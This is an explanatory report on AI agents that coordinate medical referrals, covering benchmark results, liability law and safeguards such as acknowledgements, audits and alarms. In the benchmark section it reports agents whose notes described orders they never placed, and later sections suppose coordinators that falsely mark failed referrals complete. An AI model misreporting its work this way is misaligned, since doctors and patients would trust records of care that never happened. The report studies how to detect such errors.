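Even if every agent does what its owner wants, the people involved may misunderstand one another. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) illustrates this with Alex, a fictional 16-year-old with kidney disease. His doctor prescribes a strict low-salt diet. Alex and his parent agree to it, but Alex finds it hard to refuse the food his friends share at school. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans and gets suggestions that do not fit the family's budget, food preferences or school schedule.

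Alex's doctor cares most about protecting his kidneys, his parent about following the plan, and Alex about living normally. None of them says this at the visit. The chatbot answers the parent's question without any information about what Alex finds difficult, and the doctor never sees its advice. By the next visit, Alex has not kept to the diet consistently.

Chung and colleagues propose an assistant that serves everyone involved. Before an appointment, it could help Alex record his meals and note when the diet was hardest to follow. It would then give the family and the doctor the same summary, and the doctor would still make the clinical decisions. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the case was realistic, but nobody has tested such an assistant on it. The shared summary could become less accurate if Alex stopped recording his lapses because his parent would see them.

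The case concerns a family and one clinic, but the argument also applies to independent providers. If the family practice and the lung clinic disagree about what "soon" means, each organisation's agent could follow its owner's rule and the disagreement would remain. An agent working for both could point out the disagreement, but only if its developer had designed it to compare what each organisation meant rather than just pass on the word.

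### How well agents complete tasks in patients' records

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 100 tasks based on real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. The tasks included following up incidental findings, such as a lung nodule on a scan done for another reason. Each agent worked in a test copy of a record system, where it could search a patient's history, order tests, make referrals and write notes. A task counted as complete only if the agent passed every check. Some checks confirmed that an order or referral existed in the record.

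| Model | Average share of tasks completed | Completed at least once in three runs | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open-source model | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.5 failed every run on about 43% of the tasks, and some but not all runs on another 29%. A practice that tried the agent only once on a task in the second group could misjudge its reliability.

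Each task had an average of 6.7 checks, and an agent had to pass every one to complete the task. An agent that passed each check 89% of the time would complete only about 46% of tasks, if its failures were independent. The two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

About a fifth of GPT-5.5's failed checks concerned actions. In the most common of these failures, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order or referral. A doctor who read the note could reasonably think the referral had gone out. In Spokane, staff could later find the signed order in a queue, but in this case no order would exist.

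The benchmark is probably harder than clerical coordination, because clinical reasoning accounted for the largest share of failures, and an agent that only sends referrals and chases replies would need less clinical reasoning. However, each agent worked within a single record and did not have to deal with another organisation that might misread a message or fail to answer. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

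Tests of referral agents also need to cover the steps before a search or booking, when an agent may have to ask for missing details, turn a vague need into search terms and check whether the person meets a service's conditions. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that refer people to social services, notes that earlier tests of how agents use software were not designed for this work.

### What companies count as success

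Companies that sell agents tend to report earlier steps, such as calls and bookings. Kayser reports Amazon's claim that calls at UC San Diego Health, which used to average four minutes, are now about a minute shorter and that 30% fewer callers hang up before getting through. If this is right, it is more convenient for callers, and some who would have given up may now get an appointment. But the figures are Amazon's own and do not show how many patients received the care they needed.

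Sierra, another developer, reports that its agent doubled mammogram bookings. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) identifies completed screenings as the next thing to measure. In the US health systems described earlier, more referrals dropped out before booking than after, so more bookings could make a large difference. The additional patients may be less likely to attend, but even if only half of them attended, more women would be screened.

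### The lung-nodule referral between agents

Suppose the family practice, the lung clinic and the woman with the nodule each use an agent. The practice's agent sends the referral, the clinic's agent offers appointments, and the woman's agent chooses one. This could take minutes instead of days, and she would not have to wait on the phone. Each row of the table shows a different way the two organisations' records could come to disagree.

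| Event | Family practice's record | Lung clinic's record |
|---|---|---|
| The practice's agent sends the referral to a clinic with a similar name. | "Sent" | No referral |
| The clinic's agent reads "soon" as routine and picks another specialist. | Urgent, with the named specialist | Routine, with someone else |
| The woman's agent finds an earlier visit elsewhere. | Waiting for the lung clinic | "Patient did not respond" |
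| Her agent moves the visit to a more convenient date. | The original date | The new date, six weeks later |
| The specialist sees her and asks the practice to arrange another scan. | "Visit complete" | "Practice to arrange scan" |
| The clinic's agent sends the reply to a doctor who has left. | Waiting for a reply | "Reply sent" |

Medda and Gong's contracts would help with some of these. If the practice's task stayed open until the right clinic accepted the referral, the misdirected referral and the missing reply would both show up as overdue. But the clinic could accept the referral in good faith and still treat it as routine, and both organisations' systems would then show a successful handoff.

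Version checks have a similar limit. They stop an agent from acting on an old copy of a record only if the newer copy is in the same system. The practice and the clinic keep separate records, so the practice's software cannot detect a change to the clinic's appointment date unless the clinic sends an update.

Protection against duplicates also works best within one system. Medda and Gong's design gives each action a unique key so that a repeated message does not cause a second booking. If the practice's agent and the woman's agent each asked the clinic for an appointment, their requests would carry different keys, and the clinic could book her twice. If her agent then cancelled the extra visit, the practice might receive a notice that she had cancelled her appointment.

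## Who pays and who answers when an AI coordinator harms a patient

No court seems to have ruled on an AI coordinator yet, but a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision about a heart-screening programme is a useful guide. A clinic had licensed a software company's product, and a contract left medical decisions to the clinic. The company defeated a negligence claim but still had to face a fraud claim.

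### The heart-screening case

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to have his heart checked. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December. Two family doctors owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health, which had a licence to use a screening programme from HeartWise, a company in Texas. The opinion, published in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, describes how they divided the work:

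1. The clinic's staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise.
2. HeartWise's staff entered them into its software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal.
3. HeartWise returned the report to the clinic. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed it.
4. The clinic's doctor read the report and decided what care the patient needed.

Sampson's report labelled his heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's owners testified that, as far as he knew, HeartWise received only the measurements, and that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. In September, a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother and, according to his mother, in effect told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October from an inherited heart condition.

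His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld part of that judgment and reversed the rest.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against HeartWise | Ended | The alleged mistakes concerned diagnosis and care, which were the clinic's job. |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that the company's website helped persuade Sampson to go. |
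| Fraud, against the clinic | Ended | He was already there for his appointment when he saw HeartWise's sign and brochure. |
| Negligence, against the clinic and both doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it. |

The ruling sent the revived claims back to the trial court without finding anyone liable or deciding whether the doctors had been careless. One justice would also have ended the fraud claim against HeartWise, because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about it from his sister.

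### What the contract protected

Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court relied on this term only in rejecting the negligence claim against the developer, and it also had other reasons for rejecting that claim. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, therefore overstates the term's effect by writing that the developer escaped liability because of it.

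The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. It said HeartWise would have been responsible for such a mistake if it had entered the measurements incorrectly or if the software's rules had been inaccurate, but Alicia Sampson had alleged neither. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but her original complaint did not say so. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise. He thought the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it.

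This reasoning may give the developer of an AI coordinator less protection than it gave HeartWise. Sending a referral to the right clinic is more like entering measurements than making a diagnosis. If a coordinator loses the lung-nodule referral, the developer cannot easily argue that the doctor had the final say, because the doctor had already decided to refer the patient. But this is an inference from one state's law, and the court was not ruling on a clerical error.

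The fraud claim would be harder to bring against the developer of an AI coordinator. Sampson's mother testified that she and her son had probably looked at HeartWise's website together, but a patient whose practice uses an AI coordinator has probably never seen the developer's advertising. The practice may have relied on that advertising and could have its own claim.

### Routes to compensation

A patient harmed by a coordinator's error could use several legal rules, which differ in what she has to prove.

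| Rule | Who pays | What the patient must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or organisation that owed her reasonable care and did not take it | Carelessness that caused her harm |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective product | A defect that caused her harm, often without proof of carelessness |
| Vicarious liability | An employer, for an employee's mistake at work | The employee's negligence, even if the employer did nothing wrong |

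A hospital is often not vicariously liable for an outside contractor, though it can be negligent in choosing or supervising one. An AI system is not an employee, so a patient who sues the hospital for negligence would usually have to identify a careless decision by the people who bought, set up or monitored the system. A product liability claim avoids this requirement, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

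An indemnification clause is a contract term in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. If the family practice had agreed to indemnify the developer, and the patient sued the developer and won, the practice would have to reimburse the developer. The clause does not reduce the patient's compensation, but it weakens the developer's financial incentive to prevent the next error.

Whichever rule she uses, the patient must show that the error made her worse off. This is hard to show when the error delayed her treatment. In the English case of *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless and did not refer him, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. His chance of surviving for ten years fell from 42% to 25%. He lost the case because even with prompt treatment he would probably not have survived that long. Some American states do compensate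 patients for a lost chance.

Most lung nodules are harmless, so most patients whose nodule referrals go missing would have no claim. A developer's system could lose many referrals before anyone sued.

### Doctors who coordinate care

Fear of lawsuits has discouraged doctors from coordinating care. Hall, Peeples and Lord (2005), in *Liability Implications of Physician-Directed Care Coordination*, cite a survey of 1,238 US physicians in which 49% named legal liability as one of the two main barriers. They searched the case law, interviewed 16 specialists in areas such as malpractice insurance and liability law, and put shorter questions to 19 other people. They found that physicians who already coordinated care had not faced demonstrably higher liability, and that insurers were willing to cover this work.

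The specialists' reasons were that better information should prevent some errors and that a doctor who refers a patient already has some duty to follow up. They also said that older patients, who need the most coordination, are less likely to sue, and that courts tend to award them less because they have fewer years of life and earnings ahead. This benefits doctors more than patients, because older people are more likely to suffer a medical injury. Liability therefore does little to deter harm to the patients who depend most on a coordinator.

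Handoffs were one exception. Some insurers charged hospitalists, the doctors who coordinate care inside a hospital, up to 50% more than other doctors. The specialists attributed the extra risk to handoffs between doctors when patients are admitted and discharged, rather than to supervising care.

According to the study, American law usually holds independent doctors liable only for their own conduct, unless they are employer and employee, partners or in some similar relationship. A family doctor is therefore not liable for a specialist's mistake. However, a coordinating doctor who makes a decision that calls for specialist knowledge may have to meet a specialist's standard. By analogy, a practice that lets its AI coordinator downgrade a referral from urgent to routine might take on more legal risk than one that only lets it pass the referral on.

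The evidence is two decades old and is mostly expert opinion, not a count of claims. It also concerns doctors, who have licences and malpractice insurance. It suggests a practice need not avoid coordinating care for fear of being sued, but it cannot show how courts would treat a practice that handed that work to software.

### What doctors, hospitals and companies want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a liability framework in late October 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) says it builds on the group's earlier guidance about governing clinical AI. The framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA believes doctors should not be the only safeguard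 against harm when they have little control over how others build and deploy AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws with three main parts, which Bettelheim sets out:

- Physicians who use an AI product as intended would have protection from liability if it injures a patient.
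- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harm from products that they require doctors to use.

The AMA's reason is that a doctor may be unable to check what an AI system has relied on. For example, a recommendation could look sensible but rest on an outdated diagnosis. Family doctors face this problem whenever they receive an AI-written discharge letter and cannot open the hospital's record.

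The protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If a developer's manual requires staff to check every outgoing referral, a doctor who checks only some might lose the protection. The developer could then write instructions that no busy practice can follow, and doctors would again be in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely control.

The proposal could also leave some patients worse off. If the law protects the doctor, and the patient cannot prove that the software was defective, she may have nobody left to sue. Compulsory insurance would not help her, because it only ensures that a developer can pay if found liable.

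Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals often cannot inspect how the systems work. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring rules that would add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Both sides have a reasonable point. Only the developer can compare results across all its customers, but a rule written for diagnostic software might be excessive for a tool that books appointments. The dispute may not affect many AI coordinators, because the FDA regulates only software that meets the definition of a medical device.

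Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says that healthcare providers in most US states are the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and answer for them. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts increasingly hold the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. Both descriptions can be true, since a patient can sue both the hospital and the developer.

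The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians must own treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and there may be no single correct answer. Somebody has to answer for the choice, and they think a clinician who will have to do so weighs the options differently from an AI system that faces no consequences.

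Their argument is convincing for treatment but does not extend far into coordination. A doctor should own the judgement about whether to investigate a nodule in a frail patient. But whether the referral reached the right clinic is a matter of fact, and a doctor's sense of responsibility does not help if the screen wrongly shows that it did. Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves a hundred AI-drafted messages without reading them would not meet that condition.

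### Who has a reason to pay for a check

Tanner reports the AMA's principle that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable. This matters even to people who never go to court, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that a coordinator handles 10,000 urgent referrals a year for a large practice and loses 20 of them. One of the 20 patients suffers serious harm, which a court would value at $500,000. Two checks are available, and either would prevent the loss:

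- The practice can telephone every clinic to confirm receipt, at $8 a call, or $80,000 a year.
- The developer can build and run an automatic check for $20,000 a year.

Both checks cost much less than the harm. But if only one in ten injured patients sues and wins, the expected cost of liability falls from $500,000 to $50,000 a year.

| Who bears the liability | Is the practice's check worth paying for? | Is the developer's check worth paying for? |
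|---|---|---|
| The practice | No, because $80,000 is more than $50,000 | Not to the developer, which saves nothing |
| The developer | No, because the practice saves nothing | Yes, because $20,000 is less than $50,000 |

If the practice bears the liability, whether by law or through an indemnification clause, neither party has a financial reason to install its own check. The practice could offer the developer $30,000 to add the automatic check, and both would gain. But the practice would have to know that referrals were going missing and have enough bargaining power to change a standard contract. NHS SBS's customers never included a performance measure for redirecting letters.

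The easiest check may depend on a provider outside the contract. A lung clinic could acknowledge each referral it receives with little effort, but the practice and the developer could not require this without an agreement with the clinic. The risk of liability would also give the clinic little reason to do it, because a clinic that never received a referral is unlikely to be at fault.

The example leaves out professional pride, reputation and concern for patients, all of which lead people to install checks they could not justify on cost alone.

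### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that the state was considering shared liability. He thinks the insurance may be a sign that technology companies are beginning to accept part of the risk, particularly for systems that act with some independence.

Without insurance, a start-up might be unable to pay a large award. The policy also means an insurer was willing to put a price on the risk. But insurance pays only if the company is liable, and a policy does not settle how a court would divide the blame between the company, a pharmacist and the doctor who first prescribed the drug. A claim by a harmed patient would be a better test, but Tanner reports no such case.

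Prescription renewal is also easier to insure than coordination because the company can record what the patient asked for, what its system decided and which drug it renewed. If a coordinator's referral goes missing between two providers, the insurer may first have to establish which organisation lost it. An insurer could require the receiving clinic to acknowledge referrals as a condition of cover.

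Some doctors object to this kind of system altogether. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March, which cites Doctronic, asks the association to draft model laws against using AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". Such a law might also restrict AI coordinators, depending on how lawmakers defined care management. For example, following up on a missing reply is part of managing a patient's care, but most practices already leave it to clerks.

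### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for a patient to claim against a developer. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a remote server, and the developer as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules.

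A patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Several provisions would help someone whose referral disappeared inside a system she has never seen:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as message logs. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
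- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.
- The developer stays liable for defects that come from its own updates, or from a failure to provide updates needed for safety.
- The developer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her.

The directive covers harm caused by defective software, not every mistake made with it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a clerk enters the wrong address and the coordinator uses it, the coordinator may have worked properly, although a court could ask why it did not check the address against a directory. A harder case is a coordinator that misdirects one referral in 1,000 when clerks misdirect one in 100. It is safer than the process it replaced, but a patient may still be entitled to expect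 that her referral will reach the right provider.

Claims against a hospital or practice for its own carelessness still depend on each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, so it would not help patients in cases like the false diabetes diagnosis in London.

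### Whether anyone has enough control and knowledge

A company can be liable for an error it could not have prevented, but people are usually thought to be morally accountable for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Habli and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody involved in AI-assisted healthcare robustly meets these conditions. Their example was an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor does not fully understand how the system reached its recommendation, and the developers do not control what it recommends for each patient.

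For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 and found no shared definition of an AI agent. They argue that this lets each group shift responsibility to others. Developers describe their systems as mere tools, while the organisations that deploy them point to marketing that promised the systems would act independently. Clinicians remain liable whether they follow harmful advice or ignore good advice.

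The interviews are good evidence of how people talk about responsibility, but they do not show how courts or regulators settle disputes. Participants said every system they knew of had a human overseeing it, and one observed that start-ups had chosen tasks such as billing and insurance approval because mistakes there seldom endanger patients. Since then, companies have begun to sell agents that book visits directly. Booking is also administrative work, but a missed appointment can endanger a patient.

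In the lung-nodule example, each party has some control and some knowledge.

| Party | What it can control | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software and its warnings | Which messages failed, if it logs them, but not always which patients were urgent |
| Family practice | Whether to use the coordinator, and who checks it | That the referral is urgent, but not whether it arrived |
| Lung clinic | Whether it acknowledges referrals | Nothing about her until the referral arrives |

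Someone can still be to blame, even though the argument is right that no one in the table has everything needed to prevent the error. If a developer knows some messages will fail and provides no warning when they do, it controls that choice and knows the risk. It can be to blame without foreseeing which patient will be harmed. A practice that never looks at its list of open referrals is in a similar position.

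The parties can also change what they know. It is hard to explain a treatment model's reasoning to a doctor, but a clinic can tell a practice that a referral has arrived. In coordination, then, people lack knowledge mostly because of how the work is set up, and those who set it up can answer for that. Habli and colleagues' argument is stronger when a coordinator misreads an ambiguous letter in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted.

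### Four ways to hire the coordinator

Suppose the AI coordinator sends the woman's information to the wrong organisation and marks the task as complete. Nobody notices for six months. By then the nodule has turned out to be cancer, and she needs harsher treatment than she would have needed at first. Her legal position would depend partly on who hired the coordinator. The table applies general American legal principles, which vary between states.

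| Who hired it | What went wrong | Her most likely claim | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The scan report went to the wrong family practice. | Negligence by the hospital in communicating a serious finding | The hospital reasonably relied on a proven system. |
| The family practice | The referral went to the wrong clinic. | Negligence by the practice in failing to follow up | The system showed the referral as complete. |
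| Her health insurer | The coordinator chose a clinic covered by her plan but used the wrong address. | Negligence by the insurer in arranging the referral | The practice was still responsible for her care. |
| The woman herself | Her agent booked a visit at a clinic that does not treat lung nodules. | A claim against the agent's developer | She accepted terms that limit the developer's liability. |

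In each case, the patient could also sue the developer for a defective product, if the court accepts that software is a product. If the hospital or the practice hired the coordinator, an indemnification clause might then require it to reimburse the developer.

The practice would have a stronger defence if it had tested the system and regularly checked a sample of completed referrals. A "complete" label is weak evidence if the practice knew, or should have known, that it meant only that a message had gone out. Hall, Peeples and Lord found that referring doctors keep some duty to follow up, which suggests that buying a coordinator would not by itself discharge that duty.

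When an insurer runs the coordinator, the practice may not have chosen the system or be able to inspect it. The AMA's November policy would make the insurer responsible if it required the practice to use the product. Under current law, the patient might face another obstacle, because a federal law on employee benefits blocks many state-law claims about coverage decisions by employer-sponsored health plans. A wrong address is not obviously a coverage decision, but the insurer could argue that choosing a clinic within its network was part of one.

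If the woman hires the agent herself, she may lose some of her protection as a patient. The developer might argue that it sold her a booking tool and never took on her care. The practice might argue that she had taken over the booking, although it would still know that it had not heard back from a specialist. In the European Union, the developer could not use contract terms to exclude liability for a defective product. In the United States, whether a court enforces such terms depends on the state and on how clearly the developer presented them.

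If staff at the organisation that received her letter by mistake read it, saw that a stranger might have cancer and did nothing, many people would also hold them partly to blame. A court might not find them liable, because she was never their patient and they may have owed her no legal duty.

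## Checks that would catch a coordinator's errors

An AI coordinator can fail to send a referral, send it to the wrong place, get its content or urgency wrong, or mark it complete when nobody has seen the patient. Eight checks could catch some of these errors, and all of them would also work with human schedulers or ordinary software.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every open task | None directly, but someone has to act when another check finds a problem | Cover for leave and staff turnover |
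| Acknowledgement by the receiving clinic | Not sent, wrong place | The clinic's time, or a link between two record systems |
| Refusal of invalid requests | Wrong place, if the address is invalid; missing content or urgency | An up-to-date directory |
| A deadline that raises an alarm | Not sent, wrong place; wrong urgency, if the deadline comes from the doctor's order | Many false alarms |
| Daily counts of items sent and received | Not sent, wrong place | Regular figures from both organisations |
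| Comparison of summaries with source documents | Wrong content, wrong urgency | Reading time, and access to the originals |
| Audits of random samples | All five, but only in the sample | Staff time for each referral |
| A patient who knows what should happen next, and by when | All except most errors of content | A few minutes' explanation, and someone to answer the phone |

Many of these checks appear in some form in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's 2017 guide to closed-loop referrals. The institute and CRICO, a malpractice insurer for Harvard-affiliated organisations, convened an expert panel for the guide. For each step of a referral, the panel listed what could go wrong and how anyone would find out. If nobody booked the appointment, the only way of finding out that it listed was the patient coming back later with the same complaint.

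The panel's recommendations are expert opinion, and the industry did not always follow them. One panel member was an executive at Cerner, and three years later Cerner's record system began failing to deliver orders in Spokane.

### Owners and definitions

The panel recommended that every step have a clear owner, and that the family practice and the specialist clinic each have a dedicated staff member to review referrals. The owner has to be a person or a staffed role, because nobody can impose consequences on an AI coordinator. Assigning a step to a role is safer than assigning it to a named person, who may fall ill or leave.

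The US government's *SAFER Guides* on safety practices for electronic records include one on test results and one on communication between clinicians. The 2016 edition of the communication guide, which the panel cites, recommends a policy to keep messages sent to clinicians who have left from getting lost. Newer editions exist, but the official measures of whether providers use the guides still use the 2016 editions.

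Two owners can still disagree about what counts as late. The panel wanted family doctors and specialists to agree on urgency levels, expected waits and the meaning of labels such as "closed" and "completed". According to a checklist from the American College of Physicians, which the guide reprints, "urgent" often means one to two days and "subacute" one to two weeks, but the checklist leaves the definitions to each area. In the lung-nodule example, the hospital could replace "soon" with a date, which neither a doctor nor an AI system would have to interpret.

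Such agreements take work, and a primary care provider may share patients with dozens of other physicians, so a separate agreement with each one is unrealistic. A standard agreement from a medical society or regional body would be more practical.

### Acknowledgement and refusal

The College's checklist lets a practice ask the specialist clinic for four notices: that the referral has arrived, when the appointment is, whether the clinic has deferred it and why, and whether the patient cancelled or did not attend. The absence of the first notice would alert the practice to a referral that never arrived, and the other three would help it find patients whose care was interrupted later.

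An automatic receipt takes little effort to send but is easy to misread. A clinic with a similar name could send one for a referral meant for another clinic, and the practice's record would look normal. A better acknowledgement would repeat the clinic's name, the reason for the referral and the urgency, so that the practice's software could compare them with the doctor's order. Like the receiver's summary in I-PASS, this would catch a misunderstanding but not something the sender left out.

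Acknowledging a message also differs from acting on it. The panel warned that clinicians have no clear definition of acknowledgement or of the responsibility that comes with it, and that a family doctor may acknowledge a specialist's note without reviewing it.

FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a record type called Task, with fields for the task's owner and its status, such as requested, received, accepted, rejected, failed or completed. Software could raise an alarm if a referral stayed at "received" for three days. The providers still have to decide who may set each status, because if the coordinator can set "completed" by itself, that status doesn't prove that a visit took place.

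When software refuses an invalid request, as the veterans' older record system did, the sender can correct it at once. Software can reject a referral if the clinic is not in the directory or if the reason or urgency level is missing. The panel wanted to make both the reason and the urgency level compulsory. But an outdated directory could block good referrals, and too many compulsory fields could lead busy staff to enter whatever the form will accept.

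### Counts and comparisons

Suppose a practice's doctors order 40 referrals in a day, the coordinator sends 39, and the clinics receive 38. One referral was never sent, and another was sent but not received. The figure of 40 must come from the doctors' orders, not from the coordinator's log, because a coordinator that overlooked an order would not have logged it.

Totals can match by accident, since a duplicate can offset a lost referral. Comparing lists of reference numbers avoids this problem. The comparison takes little staff time if software prepares the lists, but every clinic has to supply one.

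Someone has to compare the referral with its source documents to catch wrong content. Checking only the few items where an error would be dangerous is faster than checking everything. For the woman with the nodule, these would include her blood thinner, any allergies, the scan finding and the date by which she should be seen. Software can copy such items from the record instead of letting a language model reword them, and the panel recommended filling in medicines and recent results automatically. But copying would repeat any mistake already in the record. If the practice also attached the radiologist's report, the lung clinic could check the referral against it.

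For an agent that speaks to patients, the source is a conversation. Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, present a framework that experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics agreed on. Their precautions include:

- checks on the accuracy of the transcript
- a mandatory checklist for each conversation
- deliberate attempts to break the triggers that pass a patient to a person
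- authority for clinicians to override the agent.

The framework was derived from five example uses, so it is a considered list of precautions and does not measure how well they work.

### An example with 10,000 referrals

Suppose a coordinator handles 10,000 referrals and 1% of them, or 100, fail without anyone noticing. A random audit of 5%, or 500 referrals, would find about five of these failures, so it would not help the other 95 or so patients.

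The audit is much better at showing that a problem exists. It has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing all 100 failures. If it finds five, staff can estimate a failure rate of 1%, although the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2.3%.

An alarm after 30 days covers every referral, so it finds all the failures that remain open. But some sound referrals are also open at that point, for example because the patient is waiting for an appointment. If this is true of 30% of the sound referrals, the numbers are:

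- **False alarms:** 9,900 × 0.30 = 2,970
- **All alarms:** 2,970 + 100 = 3,070
- **Share that are real failures:** 100 ÷ 3,070 ≈ 3%

Staff would have to check about 31 alarms to find one failure, compared with 100 referrals in the audit. Checking all the alarms would take about 256 hours at five minutes each. The alarm finds missing patients more efficiently than the audit does, but it cannot detect a referral that arrived on time with the wrong medicines.

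Having clinics acknowledge referrals could cut the number of alarms. Suppose 60 of the 100 failed referrals never reach the right clinic, and clinics acknowledge, within three days, 98% of the referrals they receive. An alarm for missing acknowledgements would flag those 60 referrals and about 199 others, so nearly a quarter of the alarms would concern referrals that had not arrived. Staff would also find the missing referrals after three days instead of 30.

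### Proof that the visit happened

An alarm for referrals still open after 30 days does not cover those the coordinator has closed. If the coordinator falsely marks 20 of 100 failed referrals complete, the alarm catches only the other 80. A 5% audit would include about one of the 20, and the auditor would notice the error only by asking the clinic instead of trusting the coordinator's label.

Proof of completion must therefore come from the provider who saw the patient. It could be a visit note or an attendance record from the clinic's own system. The coordinator could deliver this proof but should not be able to create it. The panel also recommended keeping the specialist appointment open until the family doctor has received the specialist's plan.

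This rule would leave more sound referrals open. If specialists failed to reply to 15% of them, the low end of the range given earlier, about 1,485 of the 9,900 would stay open until someone followed up. One solution is to split the task, so that an attendance record could confirm the visit automatically while the missing reply stayed open as a separate task with a later deadline.

### Alarms that staff stop reading

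Alert overload occurs when people receive more alerts than they can handle properly. Singh, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2013) surveyed primary care practitioners in the US veterans' health system for *Information Overload and Missed Test Results in Electronic Health Record–Based Settings*. Practitioners reported a median of 63 alerts a day, and about 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively. Almost 30% said they had missed results, which delayed care. These figures are old and self-reported, but they are a reason to avoid adding 3,070 alarms of which 97% are false.

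An alarm that flags every open failure is of little use if staff ignore it. If they checked only a random third of the alarms, they would find about 33 of every 100 failures.

Jayaraman and colleagues recommend balancing precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that flag real failures, and recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. In the example, precision is 3% and recall is 100%. Waiting 60 days would improve precision, because more of the sound referrals would have closed by then, but a patient with a suspected cancer would lose another month.

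Sorting alarms by urgency is safer than delaying them all. The panel recommended an escalation procedure for high-risk referrals. If one referral in ten is urgent and the same percentages apply, the urgent group would produce 307 alarms, or about six a week if the 10,000 referrals are a year's work. A practice could reasonably phone about each one. It would have to take the urgency from the doctor's order, because a referral that the coordinator had wrongly marked "routine" would otherwise wait with the routine ones.

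### Trials of tracking systems

In *Electronic Trigger-Based Intervention to Reduce Delays in Diagnostic Evaluation for Cancer*, Murphy, Wu and colleagues (2015) report a randomised trial of software that searched patients' records for abnormal findings with no sign of follow-up. The trial included 72 primary care practitioners at two US sites. Staff reviewed the flagged records, then emailed the practitioners and phoned them if necessary. After about seven months, 73.4% of flagged patients in the intervention group had received a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 52.2% in the control group.

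For possible colorectal cancer, the median time to evaluation was 104 days with tracking and 200 days without it. The trial had only 19 patients flagged for possible lung cancer, too few to tell whether tracking helped them. Part of the benefit may have come from the staff who reviewed the records first, because they spared practitioners many false alarms. An AI coordinator that forwarded every alarm might not do as well.

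A practice may be able to track referrals with the software it already has. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, ran a project in which outpatient sites used their existing technology to track test results and referrals, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

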